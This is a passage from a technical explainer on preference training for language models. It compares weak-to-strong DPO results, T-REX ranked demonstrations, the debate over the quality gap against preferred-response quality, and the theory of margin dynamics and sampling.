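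Imitating either teacher would pull the student towards a worse position. The difference between them behaves otherwise. Both arrows point partly towards the truth, the stronger teacher's more so, and subtraction leaves a component in the right direction. It also leaves a sideways component made up of the teachers' mistakes. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \,\langle s_0, s_\Delta \rangle$$

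The cosines of the angles between the truth and the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student are $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$. The vectors $s_0$ and $s_\Delta$ are the parts of the student's arrow and of the difference between the teachers that are perpendicular to the truth, and the inner product in angle brackets measures how far they align. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student's arrow approaches the truth. The right side is large when the teachers' mistakes reinforce mistakes the student already makes.

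In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this overlap is usually small. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs satisfy the condition.

Training must also stop in time, because the sideways errors build up. In the simple case where the mistakes of the student and both teachers are exactly at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy rises from 80.0% to a peak of about 80.2%. It returns to 80% after roughly twice as much training, and with unlimited training it falls to about 57%, below even the weaker teacher. The theorem shows that the first steps go in the right direction, but the gain in this example is very small.

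Geng and colleagues' result applies to DPO only by analogy, because they prove it for a loss that has no reference model and does not reduce a pair's weight once the student orders it correctly. Under this loss, every disagreement between the teachers has equal influence on the student throughout training, so the eventual collapse may be steeper than any that DPO would produce.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

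The idea that a learner can outperform its examples by comparing them is older than DPO. Researchers in robotics and game playing often use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains an agent to maximise it. Standard versions infer a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, so the agent inherits the demonstrator's mistakes.

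*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX uses a Bradley-Terry-type loss to fit a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations, then trains an agent on that reward with reinforcement learning. Rankings rule out some reward functions that demonstrations alone allow. For example, a reward that is always zero makes any demonstration optimal, but it can't give a better demonstration a higher total than a worse one.

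T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations in each of eight Atari games, all from partly trained agents. It beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring 221 in Breakout compared with 32, though the published scores are from the best of three training runs. When crowdworkers ranked the demonstrations, 63% to 88% of the resulting labels were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. The low end of that range is similar to how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled the dialogue data.

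In a follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove that this kind of extrapolation produces an agent better than the demonstrations whenever the room for improvement above them exceeds the sum of two errors. One error comes from the gap between the agent's behaviour and optimal behaviour, and the other from inaccuracy in the learned reward. Poor demonstrations leave more room for improvement, so they are easier to beat. The same reasoning suggests that the preferred responses in the Anthropic dataset, which were hesitant and sometimes wrong, were fairly easy for DPO to improve on.

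The follow-up also removes the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, trains an agent to imitate the demonstrations, then adds increasing random noise to the agent's actions and ranks the results by assuming that noisier play is worse. As with the two weak teachers, the useful information comes from the difference between a mediocre example and a worse one.

T-REX's failures show that extrapolation can fail. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the trained agent scored nothing, probably because the learned reward was inaccurate beyond the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured longer games over winning. T-REX does at least use its learned reward to score new behaviour that the agent tries during training, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset never scores new responses. DPO's success on responses outside the pairs therefore depends entirely on how the network generalises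 from the responses in them.

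## When models exceed the preferred responses and when they do not

One way to test this generalisation is to train a model on pairs in which both responses are worse than what it already writes. If the model still improves, copying cannot explain the improvement. Geng and colleagues, who proved the two-teacher theorem, ran several such experiments on language models, the first using a trait that a program can count.

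### Three bold sections over two

When Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to include bolded sections in its answers, it wrote 5.9 on average. They then had the model write answers with an exact number of sections, collected 16,384 training examples and used them for SFT and DPO.

| Training | Sections in preferred response | Sections in rejected response | Sections the model writes afterwards |
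|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers lowered the number of sections the model wrote, as imitation should. DPO on pairs where a three-section answer was preferred to a two-section one raised the number to 81, although no response in those pairs had more than three. Reversing the preference cut it to about one, and pairs with equal section counts left it almost unchanged. The rise therefore comes from the difference in section count within the pairs and isn't a general effect of DPO training.

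Nobody would want the resulting model, which turns almost every word into a bold heading in the sample that Geng and colleagues print. The preference pairs indicate which way to change the number of sections, but not when to stop. SFT also overshot. Training on nine-section examples took the model to 24.6 sections, so real SFT is less exact than the ideal imitator in the theory.

### Weak answers to ordinary prompts

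To test general quality, Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored many models' responses to the same prompts. They removed every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. The best remaining model was rated 1091, below the weaker of their two students, the same 3B Llama, which was rated 1103. They trained each student on the remaining data, once with SFT on the preferred responses and once with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

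| Student | Before training | After SFT on preferred responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT hurt performance much more than DPO helped it. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, SFT lowered the larger student's score by 18.3 points, from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it by 2.9 points, from 78.2 to 81.1.

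A model's rating is an average, so some of the preferred responses may have been better than what the students would have written. To rule this out, Geng and colleagues next had the 8B Llama answer 50,000 prompts at temperature 0, then used its own answers as the preferred responses and the 3B Llama's as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

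This experiment has the cleanest design in the paper but shows the smallest effect. IFEval accounts for half of the net gain, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3 points. But the team chose the training settings using only one of the eight benchmarks, so the other seven were a fair test.

### A 3B model as the source of preferred responses

The largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through SFT but no preference training. In the institute's own recipe for preference training, strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of roughly $10,000.

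Geng and colleagues reused the prompts from the original data but generated new responses with weaker models. In their best dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct wrote every rejected one, and no judge checked which was better. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o gave these preferred responses an average of 3.98, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data. The next table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

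| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several stronger models | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, because the 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds, though the Tülu team also picked its best seed. There is better evidence that weak pairs can match strong ones. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, its labels matched the rule "the bigger model is better" 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave 62.9. SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use a reference model, reached 62.4. Another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the weak pairs and to 54.8 with its original preference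 data.

The averages don't show where the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, overtook the model it learned from, Qwen 3B. It could do so only on the seven of 11 benchmarks where it started with a lower score.

| Benchmark | Tülu before DPO | Tülu after DPO | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests, scored by a judge model) | 12.2 | 36.1 | 17.8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 76.0 | 83.4 | 77.7 |
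| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 57.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.4 | 90.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming, more tests) | 79.8 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

Tülu passed Qwen 3B on three of the seven benchmarks where it had trailed, one of them by only half a point. On MATH it gained 11 points but still finished 20 behind. On the four benchmarks where it already led, it gained another 0.2 to 7.3 points. The Llama pairs also clearly show extrapolation. Llama 3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below Tülu's initial 76.0, yet Tülu reached 81.5 after learning to prefer Llama 3B's answers to Llama 1B's.

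AlpacaEval 2 accounts for over a third of the total gain from the Qwen pairs, so the average reflects chat style as well as skill. All these figures come from comparing two models on benchmarks. Unlike the 2023 dialogue experiment, Geng and colleagues' study did not have a judge compare the trained model's answers with the preferred responses themselves.

The model that gives the preferred answers can also be worse than the other model in some respects. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak (to get past its refusals with a specially written prompt) than Qwen 1.5B. After Tülu learned to prefer the 3B model's answers, its average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu picked up this weakness along with the useful differences. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet the Llama pairs still lowered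 Tülu's resistance to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, and the team suspects the prompts that all these datasets share. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), preference pairs with neutral content can also make a model more inclined to agree with its user. The paper's tests include pairs that match a large model with a small one.

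### How large the gap must be

Geng and colleagues paired each larger Qwen 2.5 model with each smaller one, across seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for 21 pairings. For each pairing, they built a dataset from 100,000 prompts with the larger model's responses as the preferred ones, measured the average quality gap using GPT-4o's five-point scores, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the dataset. Performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. The pairing of Qwen 1.5B with 0.5B fell below it, perhaps because Qwen 1.5B was the only source of preferred responses much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

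Training on two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. During this training, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop, known as likelihood displacement, does most harm when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

They also compared SFT on each source's preferred responses with the best DPO result among that source's pairings. SFT helped only when the source scored higher than the student, and its benefit kept growing with the source's strength. DPO helped with every source, but its benefit hardly grew once the source was as good as the student. The best DPO run with preferred responses from Qwen 3B beat SFT on responses from Qwen 72B. The student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already gone through SFT on strong data, so further SFT may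 have had little to add.

The curve cannot separate the effect of the gap from that of the preferred responses' quality, because using a larger model as the source usually raises both. The two failures are more informative, because their preferred responses came from the strongest model in the family, yet training on them gave worse results than no training.

### The case for preferred-response quality

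Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, start from the same model but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and that the gap matters much less.

Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

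$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the preferred responses than the rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, their distribution $\pi_l$ cancels with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the optimum is $\pi_w$, the distribution of the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues take this as a reason not to expect a model much better than its preferred responses.

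But that is a special case, and the same formula allows others. Imagine that every answer is either good or bad, and that only the share of good answers differs between sources. With β at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Starting model | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% good | 90% good | 50% good | 90% good |
| 80% good | 60% good | 50% good | 86% good |
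| 50% good | 90% good | 88% good | 55% good |

The first row is the special case. In the second, the student improves even though both sources are worse than it is. In the third, both sources are far better than the student but nearly equal to each other, so the student improves a little and stays well below them. A smaller β makes every effect stronger. At β = 0.1, the value Pan and colleagues use in their experiments, the first student reaches almost 100% and the third reaches 89%.

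The formula therefore fits both weak pairs that help a stronger student and strong pairs that barely help a weak one. It does not explain why the two 72B pairings made the student worse, because an ideal learner would have gained something from them.

Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. They infer that DPO can make good responses more likely only if the dataset contains them. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on some can change the probability of others. The answers with 81 bold sections show how far a network can extend a trend beyond the data.

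### What the controlled comparisons found

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, Pan and colleagues gathered five responses with different reward-model scores and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of these responses and averaged three runs for each. The gap below is the difference between the average reward scores, so it is not on the five-point scale used in the previous experiments.

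| Preferred over rejected | Gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 |
| Low over worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |
| Medium over worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| High over worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Best over high | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| Best over worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |

"Best over high" has the smallest gap in the table but the second-highest score, which is hard to explain if the gap matters most. Narrower comparisons also suggest that the gap isn't the main factor. When Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses and widened the gap by changing the rejected ones, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 0.8 and 1.4 points in two comparisons. When they kept the gap roughly constant and improved the preferred responses, scores rose by 7.1 and 8.7 points. Better preferred responses raised scores on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K by less, between 0.7 and 3.1 points.

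They then studied a form of online DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the model being trained generates new rejected responses throughout. They proved that this is approximately SFT on the preferred responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Since a model's probabilities add up to one, lowering the probability of its own samples, each in proportion to how often it occurs, has no net effect on average. So when every pair has equal weight in the update, the rejected responses contribute nothing on average, and the model only learns to imitate the preferred ones.

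The weights are nearly equal only early in training or while the model has changed little. In the UltraFeedback experiment, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and plain SFT on the same preferred responses scored 35.8. Online DPO also led on each of the other four benchmarks, by less than a point.

Ordinary DPO with "best over worst" pairs used the same preferred responses and did better than the online version on those four benchmarks, by 0.7 points on GSM8K, about 3 on MMLU and IFEval, and 4 on TruthfulQA. It did about a point worse on AlpacaEval 2. Contrasting the preferred responses with bad answers therefore helped with some skills. The online result also depends on where the rejected responses come from, so it doesn't necessarily apply to DPO in general.

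### How far the two accounts conflict

The two teams agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that widening the gap brings diminishing returns. Widening it further added little in the reward-model experiments, possibly because most of the gaps were already past the point where the Qwen curve levels off, but nobody has compared the two scales to check. Low-quality pairs also helped in both sets of experiments, and even "low over worst" pairs doubled the student's AlpacaEval 2 score.

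Once the preferred responses are as good as the student's own, Geng and colleagues find almost no further benefit, while Pan and colleagues find a large one. Several differences in setup could explain the disagreement.

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they measure success. The evidence for preferred-response quality comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges open-ended answers. The evidence for the gap between preferred and rejected responses comes from an average over 11 benchmarks, many of which have fixed correct answers. The teams also vary quality in different ways. Geng and colleagues change which model writes all the preferred responses, while Pan and colleagues use a reward model to pick the best of several responses to each prompt. Picking responses with a reward model favours traits that automated judges score highly, and AlpacaEval 2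 may reward the same traits.

The training settings also differed. Pan and colleagues used the same settings for all datasets, with a β of 0.1 and two passes through the data. Geng and colleagues made one pass, tuned the settings for each dataset and used a β of 5 or 10. They also divided each response's log-probability ratio by its length in tokens. For a 700-token response, this gives a β of 5 about the same effect on the loss as an ordinary β of 0.007, which is much less strict than Pan and colleagues' 0.1. In theory, this lets a student go much further beyond its preferred responses, but neither paper tests whether it did.

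Similar scores from very different preferred responses suggest that the setup matters a great deal. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2 after training with the best UltraFeedback responses as the preferred ones, and 36.1 with a 3B model's answers. The second run used more prompts, the best of its seeds and a different way of generating test answers, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. They still show that a model can reach about that score without good preferred responses.

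The experiments suggest that the student learns something useful only if the two responses in a pair differ somewhat in quality. Once that gap is moderate, improving the preferred response raises chat quality more reliably than worsening the rejected one. The evidence that preferred responses must be better than the student's own is much weaker for benchmarks with fixed answers.

### Results across datasets and recipes

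An earlier comparison suggested that labels matter. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 13B model, Tülu 2, separately on 14 public preference datasets. The model averaged 56.8 over six categories of skill before preference training and between 51.5 and 61.0 afterwards, depending on the dataset. Eleven datasets raised the average and three lowered it.

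Two of those three contained votes from Chatbot Arena users. The damage was mainly to safety, where the score fell from 91.8 to 58.1 with the newer one, and the team infers that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Preference training hardly changed factual knowledge, whichever dataset was used, but the best results for truthfulness and instruction following were more than 8 points higher than before the training. The Anthropic dialogue data from the 2023 experiment gave 58.1 with about 158,000 pairs, and HelpSteer, for which people rated each response on several qualities, gave 58.0 with about 9,000.

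UltraFeedback ranked first. To find out why, Ivison and colleagues sorted the models that wrote its responses into strong, middle and weak groups, and trained on 10,000 prompts from each. Training on responses from the strong group, which included GPT-4, gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weak group. The researchers conclude that good judgements about which response is better matter more than using strong models to write the responses.

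The gap differed between these groups, which may explain why this result appears to directly contradict the claim that preferred-response quality matters most. The strong models' average scores lay within 0.4 points of one another on the five-point scale, while the weak models' scores were spread over almost 0.9. The greater contrast in the weak group may have made up for its lower quality.

Developers of open models have since designed their preference data to include this gap between preferred and rejected responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes an attempt to update the previous generation's preference data by having better models write the responses, which alone brought no improvement over the old data. Pairs judged by GPT and designed to have a large gap did much better. Adding pairs that prefer a large model's response to a small model's helped further,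 because the two kinds of data improved different skills.

*Olmo 3* also reports that the best amount of preference data depends on the task, so no single stopping point suits every skill. Its unfiltered pairs were biased towards longer responses. In about a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in about a fifth of the other kind, it was at least 564 tokens longer. A model trained on the difference between two responses may learn to write at length, just as the small Llama learned to write bold headings.

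The method also transfers poorly to some smaller students. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests pairs in which one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct started from an average of 40.2 over seven benchmarks and gained 3.2 points from a mixed preference dataset. From single pairs of models it gained much less:

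| Source of the preference pairs | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Mixed dataset | +3.18 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | +1.32 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.15 |

In other runs with the same two Qwen3 pairings, the change in the average ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.6. A 32B model should write far better answers than a 0.6B one, so these pairs should have had both a large gap and strong preferred responses. A mixture of sources may matter because a single pair of models also differs in habits unrelated to quality.

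### How consistent is the improvement?

Geng and colleagues write that weak pairs "consistently" improve a stronger model. This is nearly true in their own tests if improvement is measured from the starting point, since only two of the 21 Qwen pairings fell below it. The claim is less accurate for the 14 public datasets, three of which harmed performance, and it does not hold for the small students in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

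Preference training can improve a student model without making it better than the preferred responses. Whether the student exceeds them depends on how good it was before training. A student that is already as good as the source of its preferred responses needs only a small gain to surpass it, and experiments with Llama, Tülu and Qwen models document such gains. A student that starts far below the source must first close the gap. On MATH, for example, Tülu improved greatly but still scored 20 points below a model less than half its size.

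The 2023 dialogue experiment is closer to the second kind because its small model learned from much larger ones, although the larger models' responses were often poor and therefore easier to beat. Later tests had mixed results, so "consistently" is too strong a word for that comparison, and even more so for a claim about individual prompts.

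## How fast preference training converges, and to what

Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DPO converges quickly, referring to a win-rate curve. The loss and the margin can also converge during training, but not necessarily at the same rate as the quality of the responses. Proofs about the speed of preference training concern the loss, the margin or a related quantity such as the error in the implicit rewards. They apply to quality only if the rewards behind the labels measure it.

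### One pair of responses

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive equations for how the margin changes over time. They simplify the problem drastically. The model can give only two responses to a prompt, the preferred one and the rejected one, and it learns in infinitely small steps along the exact gradient. Write $m$ for the amount by which training has widened the margin. Under DPO,

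$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The time $t$ absorbs the learning rate, so one unit of it is not one training step. The right-hand side shrinks as $m$ grows but stays positive, so the margin never stops widening. Starting from $m = 0$, the solution satisfies

$$e^{\beta m} + \beta m = \beta^2 t + 1$$

After enough training the exponential dominates, and the margin $m$ is roughly $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t)$. With β at 0.1, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 23 to the margin, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by ten billion.

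IPO's equation is $dm/dt = \tau - 2\tau^2 m$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the regularisation and $1/(2\tau)$ is the target for $m$. The distance to the target shrinks by the same factor in every unit of time, so $m$ converges exponentially.

The table shows the results of both equations with β and $\tau$ set to 0.1, for a reference model that gives the two responses equal probability. The times are not comparable between the methods, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes how fast training proceeds.

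| Training time | DPO loss | DPO: widening of the margin | DPO: share of preferred responses | IPO: widening of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 98.8% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 21.8 | nearly 100% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 45.7 | nearly 100% | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 69.0 | nearly 100% | 5.0 |

By time 100, the DPO model gives the preferred response almost every time, so nearly all the possible improvement in quality has happened. But the loss has fallen only 28% of the way to zero, and the margin grows without limit.

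### Wrong labels give the margin a limit

Suppose that raters mark the wrong response as better in a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons. The wrong labels push the margin back, and the average push becomes

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) - \varepsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)$$

The two terms balance at

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With β at 0.1 and 5% of the labels wrong, the margin settles about 29 above its starting point. Even 1% of wrong labels stops its growth, at about 46 above the start. Wrong labels affect IPO much less. They shrink its target from $1/(2\tau)$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$, so with τ at 0.1 and 5% of the labels wrong, the target falls from 5 to 4.5. The margin reaches this target at the same speed as with correct labels.

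DPO's limiting margin, multiplied by β, is the log-odds of a correct label. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same difference in reward when a share $1-\varepsilon$ of raters prefer one response, so the loss is the same whether the minority labels are mistakes or honest disagreement. Either one keeps the margin finite, but when labels are unanimous it grows without limit, as in the earlier case of a single recorded vote.

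The limit depends on averaging over right and wrong labels. This assumption is reasonable if the same comparison appears with both labels, or if the network treats similar pairs alike. If the network instead memorises each pair with its one label, no opposite label limits the margin, which can keep growing even when the label is wrong.

β also affects the speed. A smaller β weakens each push and moves the end point further away, so the time needed to reach a given lead in implicit reward grows as $1/\beta^2$. For a pair without wrong labels, a lead of 1 takes 2.7 units of time when β is 1 and 272 units when β is 0.1. This may be part of the reason why Zhang and Ranganath's DPO runs fell short of the theoretical optimum when β was small. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the updates and would cancel some of the difference.

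### Why DPO keeps pushing after SFT has eased off

Under SFT, the rejected response declines only because probabilities must add up to one, so the push against it is proportional to the probability it still has. DPO pushes it down directly, with a force that depends on the implicit rewards and not on how rare the response has become. If $p$ is the probability of the rejected response and $\eta$ the learning rate, Xu and colleagues obtain

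$$\text{SFT:}\quad \frac{dp}{dt} = -2\eta\,p^2(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\quad \frac{dp}{dt} = -2\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,p\,(1-p)$$

SFT is faster than DPO at first. With β at 0.1 and equal learning rates, its updates are ten times as large as DPO's while the two responses are equally likely. DPO's updates become larger once the rejected response's probability falls below about 4%, and at 0.1% they are 33 times as large.

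The contrast comes largely from the small β. With two responses and an evenly split reference model, the SFT loss is identical to the DPO loss at β = 1, so the pressure fades in the same way. When a model has many possible responses, the methods also differ because SFT takes probability from all responses other than the preferred one, according to how likely each is, while DPO specifically targets the rejected one.

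Xu and colleagues tested whether that targeted push matters by training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on correct and incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems. Without a push against the incorrect solutions, the model assigned the higher probability to the correct one in 66% of held-out pairs. With a quarter of DPO's usual push, it did so in about 99%. On easier school problems, it reached 95% without the push, so the effect depends on how difficult the task is. These figures measure how often the model ranks a given correct solution above an incorrect one, not how well it solves the problems itself.

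### The equations and real training runs

In the main experiment with Qwen3-8B, DPO's margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while IPO's fluctuated around its predicted value of 5. Six other models from five families showed the same difference, with final margins of 204 to 629 for DPO and 0.5 to 7.2 for IPO. This is good evidence that IPO restrains the margin and that DPO does not when the labels are clean.

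The evidence for logarithmic growth is much weaker. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin has widened by 1,540 has a weight of about $10^{-67}$ in the gradient, so training on that pair alone cannot have widened the margin that far. Training on other pairs presumably widened it too, because all pairs share the network's parameters, but the two-response equations leave those other pairs out. The margin also varied by random seed, from 152 to 2,219 after 1,000 steps. When Xu and colleagues used more than two responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two settings and worse in one, a result they call inconclusive.

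They replace β in the formulas with a smaller value, fitted to match the size of the margins. In the experiment with 500 problems, they estimated this value as β/4.4 from the run without wrong labels and used it for the other runs.

| Share of wrong labels | Predicted limit, β = 0.1 | Predicted limit, fitted value | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
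| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

One constant fits three runs here, but it was β/1.9 on a larger dataset, and nobody can yet predict it. In another series of runs, Xu and colleagues used label smoothing, which builds a fixed chance of wrong labels into the loss. The final margins were 21 to 36 times what the formula gives for the actual β, although more smoothing always produced a smaller margin, as the formula predicts.

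In those runs, the margin was also a poor guide to performance. Final margins ranged from 341 to 1,605, yet the best accuracy in each run stayed between 49% and 52%. IPO settled early, but DPO scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, for all three models in the comparison. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy peaked at margins of about 10 to 30 and then declined, and that the correlation between margin and accuracy was only 0.13 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. They treat predicting quality from the margin as outside the scope of their theory.

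### Which pairs make the error shrink fastest

When training can compare many possible responses instead of one fixed pair, its speed also depends on which ones it compares. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies this for a small set of responses, each with its own adjustable parameter and a true reward between 0 and 1. The paper tracks the error in the implicit rewards, which is the gap between the true difference in two responses' rewards and the difference the model implies.

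If training compares all pairs equally often, each step multiplies the largest possible error by at most 0.588. Mathematicians call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially, as IPO's does. Two other sampling methods mix uniformly chosen pairs with pairs in which one response tends to have a high reward and the other a low one. They achieve quadratic convergence, where each step roughly squares the error and so doubles the number of correct decimal places. One method requires the true rewards, which nobody has in practice, while the other uses the model's implicit rewards.

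| Steps | Uniform pairs | Mixed pairs, implicit rewards | Mixed pairs, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.611 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.228 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000005 |

These are guaranteed upper limits on the error. The limit falls below one in a million after 27 steps with uniform pairs and after five with either mixed sampler. Shi and colleagues also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot do better than linear convergence, so the difference isn't just the result of a loose proof.

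The logistic curve is steepest when two responses have equal rewards and flatter when one is clearly better. The same error therefore produces a weaker gradient on a lopsided pair, so no single learning rate suits every pair. Drawing lopsided pairs more often compensates for the weaker gradient. To a first approximation, one step then removes the whole error, and the remaining error is proportional to the square of the original error.

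For rewards between 0 and 1, the correction gives the most lopsided pair only 27% more weight than an even one, so quadratic convergence requires the errors to cancel very precisely. Quadratic convergence is lost when the gradient is only an estimate, as it always is in practice. In that case, Shi and colleagues prove only linear convergence for the mixed samplers, down to an error of about 14 times the noise scale.

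They then adapted the idea to language models, blending the predictions of the current model and the reference model to produce the lopsided pairs. They ran each method for three rounds on two sets of prompts. One reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

| Source of the paired responses | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
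|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current model | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

The mixed sampler scored highest on both sets in the end, but the table shows little sign that it learned faster. A faster method should pull ahead early, and after two rounds the mixed sampler was 2.6 points behind one rival on Iterative-Prompt. Its final lead there over sampling from the current model was 0.9 points, about as large as the variation between seeds. Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came simply from using the current model's responses. The same reward model labeled the training data and scored the results, so the test also doesn't show whether people would see the same gains. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such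 scores are not enough.

### Fresh samples and better samples

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theory of why sampling from the current model helps, based on how many labelled pairs a learner needs rather than how many steps it takes. A model trained on a fixed dataset sees good responses only as often as the starting model produced them. In on-policy training, the current model generates new responses in each round. These move closer to the ideal model's responses as training proceeds, so later labels are more informative.

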